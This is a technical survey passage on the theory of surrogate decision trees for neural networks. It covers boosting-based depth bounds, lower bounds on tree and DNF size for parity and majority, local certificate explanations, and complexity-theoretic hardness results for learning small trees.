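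The last step extends this from finite sets to all distributions. Trees of depth m·d with questions from H form a class of finite VC dimension. By uniform convergence, for any distribution and any ε, there is therefore a sample on which every such tree that makes no mistakes has true error at most ε. The stacked vote for that sample is one of these trees. A smaller ε requires a larger sample but no extra depth, so κ = m·d.

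### One depth, but many trees

Bressan and colleagues point out that a constant depth doesn't mean that one tree works for every accuracy. In one example, the inputs are the natural numbers, c outputs 1 only on the even ones, and the tree can ask "is the input even and at most n?" for any n. These questions have VC dimension one. A tree that asks one of them and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise has error below ε, as long as n is large enough that the numbers above it have total probability below ε. Depth one is therefore enough for every distribution and every ε, but the choice of n depends on both.

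But no finite tree computes c. A tree contains finitely many questions, and for numbers above the largest n among them, every answer is no, so all those numbers get the same label, whether even or odd. If every natural number has positive probability, each tree has a positive error, and any ε smaller than that error requires a different tree.

Which case a classifier falls into depends on the permitted questions. If they are all of the form "is the input at most n?", evenness is still approximable but no longer interpretable. On the numbers from 1 to 1,000 the labels alternate, and each question cuts the sequence in only one place, so reducing the error to 25% takes about 500 questions.

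The theorem has an equivalent form in terms of logical formulas that covers both versions of the example. Bressan and colleagues define the closure of H as the set of all classifiers that single questions from H can approximate arbitrarily well. The algebra generated by the closure contains every classifier that can be built from finitely many members of the closure using "and", "or" and "not". For a class of finite VC dimension, c is uniformly interpretable at constant depth exactly when it belongs to this algebra. Evenness belongs to the closure of the first set of questions, although no finite formula in the questions themselves defines it. With straight lines, the closure adds only different ways of treating points on the line itself. Finite formulas then define only regions with straight edges, which rules out the disc.

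### Richer questions and unequal costs

If H has infinite VC dimension, the argument for constant depth fails because the number of votes may keep growing with the size of S. The mixture argument still gives an edge, and boosting then gives a depth of order log(1/ε). Bressan and colleagues therefore prove a weaker version of the third case, in which c is uniformly interpretable at a rate that is at most logarithmic. They don't know whether constant depth is always possible here or whether some choice of c and H requires logarithmic depth.

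The theorem also extends from depth to other measures of complexity, such as the size of a logical circuit. Interpretability again implies a constant bound for split classes of finite VC dimension, and it implies a bound polynomial in 1/ε for other classes. We would expect the polynomial bound for the number of leaves, since a tree of depth κ has at most 2^κ leaves, which is a power of 1/ε when κ is logarithmic in 1/ε.

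*Of Dice and Games* (2024), by the same six people and Nataly Brukhim, extends the boosting side of the theory to mistakes with unequal costs. Under the usual error measure, boosting works for any guarantee better than 1/2, the error rate of a coin flip. The paper uses the value of a game between a predictor and an opponent to find the corresponding boundaries for arbitrary cost functions. Suppose that opening a lock wrongly costs 9 and leaving it shut wrongly costs 1. A lock that ignores its inputs and opens at random one time in ten has an average cost of 0.9, whatever the right answers are. The boundary is then 0.9, and a weak classifier has to beat that under every distribution before boosting can help. The results concern boosted predictors in general and don't bound the depth of a tree.

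### How large the constant can be

The constant in the theorem can be large. As a rough example, with ten real-valued features and questions that compare one feature with a threshold, the dual VC dimension is ten. One threshold on each feature allows all 2^10 combinations of answers, but an eleventh threshold has to share a feature with another, which makes some combinations impossible. If, for every distribution, some single question has an edge of 1/4, then by the uniform convergence bound above the vote needs about 10,450 questions, so the tree may have that many levels.

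Under the same assumptions, the logarithmic bound gives 32 levels for 1% error and doesn't reach 10,450 levels until the permitted error is around 10^(−567). The constants in the uniform convergence bound are known to be loose, but even if better ones reduced the constant depth bound a hundredfold, it would be the better guarantee only for errors below about one in a million. Removing the logarithm matters a great deal for classifying what is possible in principle, but the older logarithmic bound is more informative for a surrogate meant to be 99% faithful.

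A majority vote also underuses a tree, which can assign any label to any combination of answers instead of only counting them. Alon and colleagues exploit this with an algorithm that looks for questions whose answers differ between inputs with different labels. Once every pair of inputs with opposite labels differs on at least one question, the combination of answers determines the label.

Their algorithm gives more weight to inputs that still have many unseparated partners. For a random unseparated pair, a question with edge γ is wrong on each member with probability at most 1/2 − γ, so it is right on both, and separates them, with probability at least 2γ. Each question therefore separates at least a fraction 2γ of the remaining pairs. A set of N inputs starts with at most N²/4 unseparated pairs, so about (1/γ) ln(N/2) questions are enough to separate them all. For 1,000 inputs and an edge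 of 0.1, a tree of depth 63 can match the classifier exactly, whereas the boosting bound gives a depth of about 311.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that the depth has to grow as 1/γ², because that argument used a question whose mistakes are random. Alon and colleagues observe that the weak classifiers in the classical lower bound for boosting have no fixed VC dimension. If the VC dimension is fixed, their method also works on new inputs, and the number of questions grows only as 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors. They proved that majority votes of half-spaces can't achieve this. Their method needs a complicated rule for combining the answers, and they consider their fully general guarantee for new inputs to be of theoretical interest only.

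A large edge avoids these drawbacks, but few classifiers have one. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) measures how varied the classifiers with a given edge can be by bounding the size of the largest set of points on which every possible labelling has edge γ. If the split class has VC dimension v, this set has at most on the order of v/γ² points, and some classes reach that order. For single-feature thresholds on n features, the order is √n/γ, up to logarithmic factors, as long as n is below about 1/γ². Quadrupling the number of features then only doubles the size of the set. Halving the edge also doubles it but makes the guaranteed trees much deeper.

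### Where actual networks fall

Every classifier on n-bit inputs falls in the third case when each question tests a single bit, because a tree can test all n bits and attach the right label to each of the 2^n combinations. Such a tree is exact under every distribution. The theorem therefore puts a classifier that depends on one bit in the same case as the parity function, which depends on all n. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with eight bits per pixel has 6,272 bits, so any network that labels such images has an exact surrogate tree of depth 6,272. That tree could have as many as 2^6272 leaves.

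If we treat the inputs as real numbers instead, almost any network falls in the second case when questions compare one feature with a threshold. This happens whenever some stretch of the network's decision boundary, where its output changes, is flat and at an angle to the axes. We can place points alternately on either side of this stretch so that two features change steadily along the sequence and the others stay fixed. Each question then cuts the sequence in at most one place, so the number of questions needed grows with the number of points, as it did for the disc. The same program can therefore be uniformly interpretable as a function of 32-bit numbers but not interpretable at all as a function of real numbers. We can't tell from either result whether a tree with 50 leaves would be a good copy.

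The classification is this coarse because it has to cover every distribution, including those that place all inputs next to the boundary. The diagonal of the unit square is not interpretable with single-coordinate questions, even though a small staircase approximates it well when inputs are spread evenly. Results about less extreme distributions can give rates. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives one for functions of bounded total variation on the n-dimensional unit cube, in which the error of a suitable tree falls in proportion to the number of nodes raised to the power −1/n. By the mixture argument, such a rate can't hold for every distribution. The rate is also slow when there are many features. With 20 features, halving the guaranteed error takes about a million times as many nodes.

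Another approach is to assume that few inputs lie near the boundary. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) does this for trees trained on data, where the boundary is that of the best possible classifier. The faster the density of inputs falls towards that boundary, the faster the error due to limited data shrinks as the sample grows. This assumption is weaker than the margin around the disc, which excluded all inputs near the boundary.

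## The case that many networks have no small tree

Once we fix a distribution, we can calculate how many leaves an accurate tree needs. Parity and majority are simple functions that small networks can compute. Under the uniform distribution, where every bit string is equally likely, an accurate tree for either function must be enormous if each question tests a single bit.

### Parity

A network with one hidden layer of 101 units can compute the parity of 101 bits, outputting 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Unit j outputs 1 if at least j of the input bits are 1, and the output layer adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If three bits are 1, for example, the first three units output 1 and the network outputs 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

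If every path in a tree leaves at least one bit untested, the tree has 50% fidelity. Suppose an input reaches a leaf after the tree tests 100 of the 101 bits. The remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity is too, and either label at that leaf is right half the time. Only leaves at depth 101 do better, and each covers a single input. If those leaves cover a fraction p of the inputs, the fidelity is at most 1/2 + p/2. A fidelity of 90% therefore requires p to be at least 0.8, or about 2 × 10^30 leaves.

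Parity is an extreme case because changing any one bit always changes the output, and perhaps few networks have reason to compute it.

### Majority

The majority function is a harder example to dismiss. On 101 bits, it outputs 1 when at least 51 are 1, and a single neuron with equal weights can compute it. Flipping a given bit changes the output only when the other 100 are evenly split, which is true of about 8% of inputs.

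After reading k bits, a tree does best by outputting the majority among those bits. It doesn't matter which bits it reads, since they are interchangeable. The partial tally and the full tally behave roughly like two normal variables with correlation √(k/101), and the chance that they point in opposite directions is about

(1/π) · arccos √(k/101).

Reading half of the bits therefore gives about 75% fidelity. The formula is slightly off near 90% fidelity. Exact binomial sums give an error of 10.96% after 90 bits and 9.93% after 91, so 90% fidelity requires reading 91 bits. For 99% fidelity, some paths have to read all 101 bits, because a tree that always stops after 100 has an error of about 4%.

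A deep tree can still have few leaves, as a long chain of single-feature rules does. To bound the number of leaves, we take any tree with s leaves and at least 90% fidelity and cut it off at depth 90, turning each node at that depth into a leaf. The cut affects only inputs that reach a depth-90 node with more questions beneath it. There are fewer than s such nodes, and a random input reaches each with probability 2^(−90), so the cut adds less than s · 2^(−90) to the error. The shortened tree reads at most 90 bits, so its error is at least 10.96%. Since the original tree's error is at most 10%, s · 2^(−90) must exceed 0.0096, so s is at least 1.2 × 10^25.

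This bound must be close to the true minimum, since a complete tree of depth 91 achieves 90% fidelity with 2.5 × 10^27 leaves. Even 75% fidelity takes more than a trillion leaves by the same argument.

Both steps of this argument are standard in complexity theory. A 2023 lecture in the University of Ottawa's complexity theory course, *CSI 5138*, uses random restriction, which is closely related to truncation and fixes most of the bits at random. A small tree then usually becomes shallow, because the fixed bits settle most of its tests, while parity and majority still depend on many of the remaining bits. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) instead proves that small trees have a small average depth and that trees with a small average depth can't approximate its target function.

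The result for majority depends on its equal weights. If the weights differ and the inputs are independent, the same approximation holds with k/101 replaced by the share of the total squared weight on the bits the tree has read. If each weight is 10% smaller than the one before, the 12 largest hold 92% of the total squared weight, so a tree that reads only those 12 bits reaches about 91% fidelity with at most 4,096 leaves. Whether a neuron has a small tree depends on how many inputs it has and how evenly it spreads its weight across them. Correlated inputs can also help, because one bit then carries information about others. The case that no small tree exists is strongest for networks that combine many weak and nearly independent signals.

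### Changing the questions

These lower bounds do not hold if the tree can use different tests. A tree that can test whether at least 51 of the bits are 1 copies majority exactly with two leaves. TREPAN's m-of-n tests include this one, so TREPAN could in principle copy majority with a single split. A tree for parity can also be much smaller if it can test whether at least j of the bits are 1, for any j, because it can then find the number of ones by binary search. There are 102 possible counts, so 102 leaves and seven tests per input are enough.

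Linear questions make the tree for majority easier to read, because a person can understand "do most of these conditions hold?" But if the neuron has 101 unequal weights, the linear question that copies it is the neuron itself. Although the tree then has only two leaves, a reader still has to make sense of 101 numbers.

### Rule lists

Rule lists have an advantage over trees because their conditions can overlap, whereas the leaves of a tree must divide the inputs into separate regions. Most known results concern lists in which every rule outputs 1 and the default is 0. Such a list is equivalent to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an "or" of "and"s.

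Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, proved that a DNF with 2^((1−2ε)n) rules can copy the parity of n bits with error ε, and that this is close to the smallest possible size. A simple construction matches this size for an error of 25%. It divides the 101 bits into groups of 50 and 51 and outputs 1 if either group contains an odd number of ones. If the overall parity is odd, exactly one group is odd, so the output is right. If it is even, the groups are equally likely to be both even, which gives the right output, or both odd, which gives the wrong one, so the total error is 25%. Listing the odd patterns of each group takes 1.7 × 10^15 rules, while a tree with the same error needs about 10^30 leaves.

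*Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) showed that 2^O(√n) rules are enough to approximate majority to any fixed error. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives a bound of 2^O(√n/ε) for error ε. We can build such a list from about 0.69 × 2^w random rules, each of which outputs 1 if w randomly chosen bits are all 1. When half of the bits are 1, a rule applies with probability 2^(−w), so some rule applies about half the time. When w is large, a small surplus of ones makes each rule much more likely to apply, so the list almost always outputs 1. A small deficit has the opposite effect. The typical surplus or deficit is of order √n, and w has to be of order √n/ε to detect it reliably. For 101 bits, we can calculate that w = 37 gives an average error just under 10%, so some list with about 95 billion rules is at least 90% faithful.

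| Function of 101 bits | Leaves in a tree | Rules in a DNF |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, exact | 2.5 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Parity, 75% fidelity | at least 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.7 × 10^15 are enough |
| Majority, exact | 4.0 × 10^29 | 2.0 × 10^29 |
| Majority, 90% fidelity | at least 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^10 are enough |

For exact copies, trees and lists are almost equally large. Allowing some error shrinks the lists far more than the trees, but 95 billion rules are still too many for anyone to read. Parity is the hardest function for an exact DNF, but Blais and Tan proved that it is exponentially easier to approximate than almost every other function. For a typical function of n inputs, any DNF with a fixed error needs at least on the order of 2^n/n rules.

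General rule lists can mix rules that output 0 with rules that output 1, so the lower bounds for DNFs don't cover them. But such a list can be written as a circuit with three layers of "and" and "or" gates, and a theorem in the University of Ottawa lecture covers these circuits. After a suitable random restriction, a small three-layer circuit almost always reduces to a shallow tree on the bits that remain free. The target is still the parity of those bits or its negation, which a shallow tree gets right exactly half the time. A rule list therefore needs a length exponential in √n to beat guessing by more than a tiny amount. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so it gives no figure for 101 bits.

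### Short programs and small trees

A more general argument against small surrogates uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The Complexity Gap Theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* states that if an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

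The theorem doesn't limit how often a small tree can agree with the network. For example, any program for a lock that opens only for one randomly chosen 1,000-bit password needs about 1,000 bits to store the password. The rule "always stay shut" takes almost none, and it differs from the lock on only one of the 2^1000 possible inputs, so its fidelity under the uniform distribution is almost perfect. The theorem guarantees that this input exists but doesn't show how to find it.

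Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't reflect how large a decision tree for majority must be. A one-line program computes majority, and a slightly longer one prints the tree. The network, the program and the tree therefore all have low Kolmogorov complexity, although the tree is too large for anyone to read.

Two further results in the paper need correcting. One concerns random functions, whose output on each of the 2^n inputs is set by a separate coin flip. The paper claims that, with high probability, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that stores 60% of the table and guesses 0 for the rest is wrong on only about 20% of them. The proof works only for explanations shorter than about 0.18 × 2^n bits. That is still a strong limit on fidelity, but a network that computes a random function needs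 a comparable amount of information in its weights, so the result gives no example of a small network without a small copy.

The other is the corollary behind the paper's error rate for trees, the number of nodes raised to the power −1/n. Its proof shows that a tree with few leaves must have at least one wide cell, but an upper bound on the error requires all the relevant cells to be narrow. The proof also treats bounded variation as if it prevented sudden jumps, but a classifier's output jumps at its boundary. A simpler argument recovers the rate for average error when inputs are spread evenly. Cutting each of the n axes into m parts gives m^n cells, and a well-behaved boundary crosses only on the order of m^(n−1) of them. The tree can label all the other cells correctly, so its error is of order 1/m. This limits the size of the best tree from above, so it gives no reason to think that small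 trees don't exist.

### When the tree is the harder one to copy

Some trees are also hard for networks to represent. Kumar studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. The difficulty of representing a function is measured by, roughly, the total size of the weights that such a network needs, with no limit on the number of units. That total is infinite for a tree that outputs exactly 1 inside a box and 0 outside.

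The reason is easiest to see in one dimension, where the cost is essentially the sum of the absolute changes in slope. A step that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance h has a slope of 1/h. The slope changes by that amount at each end of the rise, so the cost is 2/h, which grows without limit as the step gets sharper and h approaches zero. With more than one feature, smoothing each question separately generally still leaves the cost infinite. Blurring the whole function with a Gaussian makes the cost finite, but Kumar's bound on that cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

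This obstacle applies only to matching the tree's score. Kumar constructed a smooth score of finite cost that reaches 1 exactly on the box, so thresholding it at 1 reproduces the tree's labels perfectly. Fidelity for surrogates is defined by comparing labels, and by that measure a shallow network can easily copy a box. The lower bounds for parity and majority still hold under this measure because they count only disagreements between labels.

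### Explaining one input at a time

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, accept that many models have no tree of manageable size, but argue that explaining one decision doesn't require writing down the whole tree. Each input follows a single path, so an algorithm can work out just the questions on that path. The full tree exists only implicitly, as the set of answers the algorithm would give if asked about every node.

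The explanation for an input x is a certificate, meaning a set of features whose values in x nearly settle the output. If we keep those features fixed and choose the others uniformly at random, the network must give the same output as on x with probability at least 1 − ε. To find one, the algorithm:

1. estimates, for each unread feature, how much fixing it would reduce the network's sensitivity to small random changes in the input;
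2. adds the feature with the largest reduction to the certificate and fixes it at its value in x;
3. repeats this until it reaches a preset depth;
4. samples random inputs that share the fixed values, and returns the certificate only if the network's output is stable enough.

The sensitivity measure also works for an output that is 1 exactly when two particular binary features differ, a case where programs that score one feature at a time fail. Fixing one of the two features reduces the sensitivity, even though the output remains equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, the output changes 9.5% of the time before either feature is fixed and 5% of the time after one is fixed.

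The time this takes depends on the tree's depth rather than its number of leaves. The explanations are consistent with one another because they come from the same tree, and a user can ask for its first few layers to get a partial view of the whole network. But the implicit tree needs 99.875% fidelity for the guarantee of Blanc and colleagues to provide certificates that are 95% reliable on 95% of inputs.

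The depth of such a tree depends on how short the certificates are. Let C be the size of the smallest exact certificate, averaged over all inputs. Using a theorem by Clifford Smyth, Blanc and colleagues prove that some tree with error at most ε has a depth of at most a constant times

C²/ε⁹.

The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, so short explanations for most decisions imply a tree of limited depth even when the network has millions of inputs. In practice, the bound is far too loose to be useful. For C = 2 and an error of 10%, it allows a depth of four billion levels, before including the constant. The tree that the algorithm builds may have to be even deeper. The guarantees also apply only to binary features and the uniform distribution.

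This approach fails completely for parity, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 unless the certificate contains every bit. Majority shows that a tree can also give very long explanations for decisions that have short ones. If the output is 1, we can pick 13 bits that are 1, and those alone make the output 1 with about 92% probability when the other 88 are random. But picking them requires seeing the input first. A tree has to choose which bit to read next without seeing the unread ones, which all have the same score in a majority vote. We estimate that a tree must read about 80 bits before half of the inputs have a 90% reliable certificate on their path.

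### Short reasons without a shallow tree

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a classifier interpretable if every decision has an exact explanation using at most k features, for some small k. This holds precisely when the classifier and its negation each have a DNF with at most k features per rule.

If a classifier has a tree of depth k, every decision has a reason of at most k features, because the path to a leaf is itself a reason. But some classifiers with reasons this short need a deeper tree. The majority of 2k − 1 bits has reasons of k bits, while an exact tree needs depth 2k − 1. The gap is proportionally larger for "a and b, or c and d", where every decision has a reason of two features but a tree needs depth four.

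The tree's depth can't exceed k². Any reason for outputting 1 must conflict with any reason for outputting 0 on at least one feature, since otherwise some input would satisfy both. So when a tree reads all the features in one remaining reason for 1, at most k of them, it also reads at least one feature from every remaining reason for 0. After k rounds, the tree has read every feature in any remaining reason for 0, and the output is settled.

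A tree of depth k² can still be very large. Suppose five rules each require five different features, 25 in total. There are 5^5 = 3,125 inputs that lack exactly one required feature from each rule. No two of these inputs can share a leaf in an exact tree, because the path to the leaf must test the missing feature from each rule. An exact copy of the five rules therefore needs at least 3,125 leaves. This bound doesn't apply to approximate copies. Under the uniform distribution, a tree that always outputs 0 is already about 85% faithful to the rules.

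Cooper and colleagues prove that k^k rules are always enough for a classifier with reasons of at most k features, however many features there are in total. They also propose a family of formulas called nested k-DNFs, which an algorithm can build directly from data. Each formula has a k-by-k grid of features or their negations, and each of its rules takes some number of entries from the left end of each row, at most k in all. Every such formula has reasons of at most k features for both outputs.

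They compared these formulas with CART trees of depth k on 11 datasets, using the recorded labels instead of a network's outputs. At k = 6, the trees were more accurate on nine of the 11. The formulas can also model the negative class, and if the better version is chosen for each dataset after the fact, the formulas win on five datasets, lose on five and tie on one. In most cases, the formulas had fewer than half as many rules as the trees had leaves. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, the formula averaged fewer than three rules and the tree about 27 leaves, but the tree was 99% accurate and the formula 90%.

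## The case that a small tree cannot be found even when it exists

Suppose a network on 1,000 binary features agrees everywhere with some tree of 64 leaves. Greedy programs can miss this tree completely, as they do when the label depends on whether two particular features differ. Trying every tree of that size is hopeless, since there are about 10^243 of them. Learning theorists have studied how much better an algorithm can do since the 1980s. The answers depend on how large a tree the algorithm may output, how much error it may make, and whether it can query the network.

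### Searching by rank

In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published what is still the fastest known algorithm that works for every input distribution. It searches by rank, the depth of the largest complete binary tree that fits inside a tree. A tree with 64 leaves has rank at most six, so the algorithm draws a sample and looks for a tree of rank six or less that fits every example. To find a tree of rank at most r, it:

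1. returns a leaf if all the examples have the same label, and fails if they don't and r is 0;
2. otherwise picks a feature that splits the examples into two groups, and searches each group for a tree of rank at most r − 1;
3. joins the two trees under that feature if both searches succeed;
4. if only one search succeeds, searches the other group again for a tree of rank at most r, and gives up altogether if there isn't one;
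5. if both searches fail, tries the next feature.

This covers every case, because at most one of the two subtrees below the root of a rank-r tree can have rank r. Giving up in step 4 is safe, since a tree that fits all the examples would also fit that group. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes the method as backtracking over all trees of small rank.

Only step 4 starts a search without lowering the rank, and it does so at most once for each group of examples. This limits the number of searches to roughly n^(2r)/r!, which is n^O(log s) for a tree with s leaves. Such a running time is called quasipolynomial because the exponent grows, but only logarithmically with s. For n = 1,000 and s = 64, the limit is about 10^33 searches, which would take three million times the age of the universe at a billion per second. That is a worst case, but even without the factor of two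 in the exponent, 1,000^6 steps would take 32 years.

The output can also be far larger than the target. A tree of rank six on 1,000 features can have up to 1.4 × 10^15 leaves. *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees* proves that the VC dimension of these trees equals that maximum, so guaranteeing accuracy on new inputs takes on the order of 10^15 examples. If an algorithm always returned a tree with 64 leaves, about 57,000 examples would be enough for 1% error. Given 57,000 examples, the 1989 algorithm would return a tree with at most 57,000 leaves, because every leaf must hold an example, but the tree would not be guaranteed to be accurate.

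Insisting on the smallest possible tree makes the search slower still. According to Koch and colleagues, the standard method is dynamic programming, which takes time exponential in the number of features, n. One version finds the smallest tree for every way of fixing some of the features. Each feature can be 0, 1 or free, so there are 3^n cases, or about 10^477 for 1,000 features. If the tree is known to be at most six levels deep, only the cases that fix up to six features matter, but there are still about 9 × 10^16 of them.

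### Learning from examples alone

Researchers have argued that no algorithm can do much better. They use reductions to prove that a fast tree-learning algorithm would also quickly solve another problem that seems to have no fast solution. For an NP-hard task, that problem can be SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of tree learning is NP-hard. Pitt and Valiant published the first such result for PAC learning in 1988, crediting it to an unpublished manuscript by Angluin. A medical example shows how the 1988 proof works. A hospital has tests that each detect some diseases, and it wants the smallest set of tests that together detect every disease. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. In the corresponding learning problem, each test is a feature, and the data consist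 of one patient with each disease, labeled 1, and one healthy patient, labeled 0, whose tests are all negative.

In any tree that fits these patients, the healthy patient follows the path on which every answer is no. Every ill patient has to leave that path, so the tests on it together detect every disease. If the smallest panel has k tests, the tree needs at least k questions, and a chain of k questions is enough, so finding the smallest tree is as hard as finding the smallest panel. The argument fails if the tree may misclassify even one patient, so with m diseases it applies only to error rates below 1/(m + 1).

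It also does not rule out finding slightly larger trees, because a simple greedy method finds a panel that is at most a logarithmic factor larger than the smallest one. *The Complexity of Learning Decision Trees* (Koch, 2025) explains how to magnify the difference in tree size. The method replaces each test result with ℓ random bits whose parity equals the result, so a tree has to read all ℓ bits to learn anything about that test. If some panel has k tests, a tree with 2^(kℓ) leaves is exact. If every panel needs at least k′ tests, every tree with fewer than 2^(k′ℓ/8) leaves has an error of at least 1/(4N), where N is the total number of tests and diseases. When k′ is 16 times k, 2^(k′ℓ/8) is the square of 2^(kℓ).

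The results in the table below rest on assumptions of different strengths. The safest is that SAT has no randomised polynomial-time algorithm. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that SAT takes exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. Gap-ETH extends this to the easier task of telling satisfiable formulas from those in which at least a fixed share of the clauses fail under every assignment. A fourth assumption, W[1] ≠ FPT, is weaker than ETH. Under it, no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a graph in time Φ(k) times a fixed power of the graph's size, for any computable function Φ.

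The comparison comes from *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024). In every row, some tree with n leaves labels all the examples correctly. A "tiny" error shrinks as a power of 1/n, and an error "near 1/2" is below one half by an amount that also shrinks as a power of 1/n. The constant c is positive and can differ between rows.

| Result | Output size allowed | Error allowed | Running time ruled out | Assumption |
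|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and Valiant, 1988 | n | Tiny | Polynomial | SAT has no randomised polynomial-time algorithm |
| Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp, 1996 | n^(1+o(1)) | Tiny | Polynomial | SAT has no randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithm |
| Alekhnovich and colleagues, 2009 | Any | Tiny | Polynomial | ETH |
| *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* | Any | Tiny | Below n^(c log log n) | ETH |
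| Koch and colleagues, 2023 | n | 1% | Polynomial | SAT has no randomised polynomial-time algorithm |
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Any | Near 1/2 | Polynomial | W[1] ≠ FPT |
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Polynomial in n | Near 1/2 | Below n^((log n)^c) | ETH |
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Polynomial in n | Near 1/2 | Below n^(c log n) | Gap-ETH |

The bound in the last row has the same form as the 1989 algorithm's running time, so under Gap-ETH only the constant in the exponent could improve for learners that must return a tree of polynomial size. The thesis proves the same bound at tiny error for learners that may return a tree of any size, but the proof assumes a conjecture about approximating set cover. Before 2024, nobody had ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a tree of any size with 1% error.

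Short rule lists are also hard to find. When each rule tests at most k features, Rivest's procedure quickly finds a list that fits the data, but it may not be the shortest. Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 2^((log n)^δ) of the shortest length, for any δ below 1, unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial-time algorithm. When rules can test any number of features, they ruled out a factor of n^δ for some fixed δ > 0, unless P = NP. A list in which every rule outputs 1 and the default is 0 is a DNF formula, and Servedio cites Feldman's proof that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns DNF formulas, even with queries, unless NP = RP.

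### Trees barely better than a coin flip

The 2024 results at error near 1/2 use a form of the nearest codeword problem, which is about correcting transmission errors. A linear code protects a message with checks, each requiring some group of bits to contain an even number of ones. When noise flips bits, some checks fail, and the receiver looks for the smallest set of flips that could have caused the failed checks.

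Finding the flipped bits can be restated as a learning problem in which each check is an example. Its features are the positions it covers, and its label is whether it failed. A check fails exactly when it covers an odd number of flipped bits, so the label is the parity of the features at the flipped positions. Suppose a check on bits 1 and 2 fails, a check on bits 2 and 3 passes, and a check on all three bits passes. Flipping bits 2 and 3 explains all three results, and no single flip does.

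Assuming W[1] ≠ FPT, it is hard to tell whether k flips are enough or more than αk are needed, for any constant α. Koch and colleagues make wrong explanations fail more often so that they can use a tree-learning algorithm to distinguish these cases. In the example, the explanation "only bit 1 flipped" is wrong only about the check on all three bits.

Their first step is to give the learner random sums of checks instead of single checks. A sum covers the positions that an odd number of its checks cover, and its label is 1 if an odd number of those checks failed. "Only bit 1 flipped" is then wrong on exactly the four of the eight possible sums that include the third check. In general, a parity that is wrong about even one check is wrong on exactly half of the sums.

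The second step extends this from parities to shallow trees. A tree of depth d is a weighted sum of parities of at most d features each. If every parity of up to αk features is right exactly half the time, then every tree of depth up to αk is too.

A small tree can still be deep, so the third step replaces each feature with the parity of ℓ new random bits, as in the set cover argument. An input is then very unlikely to follow any given long path, so cutting a small tree off at a moderate depth changes few of its outputs. If k flips explain the failures, a tree with 2^(kℓ) leaves is exact. If more than αk flips are needed, every tree with up to 2^(cαkℓ) leaves has error exponentially close to 1/2. We can tell which case holds by running the learner and checking whether its tree predicts fresh examples better than chance.

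Boosting needs weak trees, and in the worst case even these are hard to find. On the examples constructed here, a tree that tests fewer than ℓ bits does no better than guessing, because any ℓ − 1 of the new bits are independent of the label. The boosting theorem of Bressan and colleagues can therefore apply only when d is at least ℓ, and ℓ has to grow with the size of the problem.

The reduction also makes an easy improvement on the 1989 algorithm less likely. An algorithm that learned trees in time n^o(log s), even with accuracy barely above 50%, would find explanations with at most O(log n) times the fewest possible flips, in time n^o(k). The best known decoding algorithms achieve only a factor of O(n/log n). Koch and colleagues note that the reduction could be a route to better decoding as well as evidence against faster tree learning, and that there is no consensus on the best possible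 factor.

### When the algorithm can query the network

Someone building a surrogate can run the network on any input, so the constructions so far don't make the search hard if the target is exactly the small function in the construction. If the target is "ill if any test in the best panel is positive", we can make one test positive at a time and see which ones belong to the panel. If it is a parity, we can flip one bit at a time and see which flips change the output.

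Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard with queries, although earlier results had given good reason to expect a fast query algorithm. They recount that Valiant's original query algorithm can turn a small monotone tree into an equally small DNF. A tree is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Bshouty's 1993 algorithm learns any small tree in polynomial time, but it outputs a three-layer formula instead of a tree.

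The proof needs a function that is easy to evaluate without knowing the solution to the hard problem, which here is finding the smallest vertex cover of a graph. A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The proof uses the function IsEdge, which takes one bit per vertex and outputs 1 only if the vertices marked 1 are exactly the two ends of an edge.

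For example, take vertices A, B and C, with edges from A to B and from B to C. IsEdge outputs 1 on 110 and 011, and 0 on the other six inputs. The vertex B covers both edges. The smallest tree asks about B first, outputs 0 if the answer is no, and otherwise checks that exactly one of A and C is 1, for a total of four questions. If we add an edge from A to C, the smallest cover has two vertices and the smallest tree has six questions. (The 2023 paper measures size in questions, which is always one less than the number of leaves.)

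The link between covers and trees holds for any graph. The input 00…0 follows the path on which every answer is no, and it must get the label 0. If no question on that path were about either end of some edge, the input for that edge would follow the same path and wrongly get 0. So the vertices on the path form a cover. Each edge's input leaves the path at one end of the edge, and the tree must then have a question about the other end, because turning that bit off changes the output. If the graph has m edges and its smallest cover has k′ vertices, the tree needs at least k′ + m questions.

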